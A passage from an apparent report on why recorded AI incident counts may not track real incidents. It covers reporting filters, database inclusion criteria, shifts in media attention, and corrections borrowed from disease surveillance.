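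*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a database as another series of filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and meet its inclusion rules. If each of these six stages keeps 80% of cases, 26% reach the database. If each keeps 90%, 53% do, so the count roughly doubles even though the number of harmful events is the same.

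A change to the criteria affects only the last stage, but the effect can be visible. As the AI Incident Database's criteria expand, editors may accept events they would once have rejected, which raises the count. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that the criteria will keep expanding at the same pace.

Changes in public attention can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that journalists may ignore individual failures once AI becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the actual number of incidents is growing faster than the recorded number.

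*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting incident counts with methods adapted from disease tracking. Its model estimates how many recent incidents people have yet to report, uses Google searches to account for changes in attention, and divides incidents by a measure of how much people use the systems. Recorded incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but if use of AI had doubled in that time, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

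The count of disasters large enough for the questions in the table should depend less on editors' effort, because journalists will report a hundred deaths in one accident whatever the database's staff are working on. Journalists may still miss the AI's role, especially if only the company involved has the logs.
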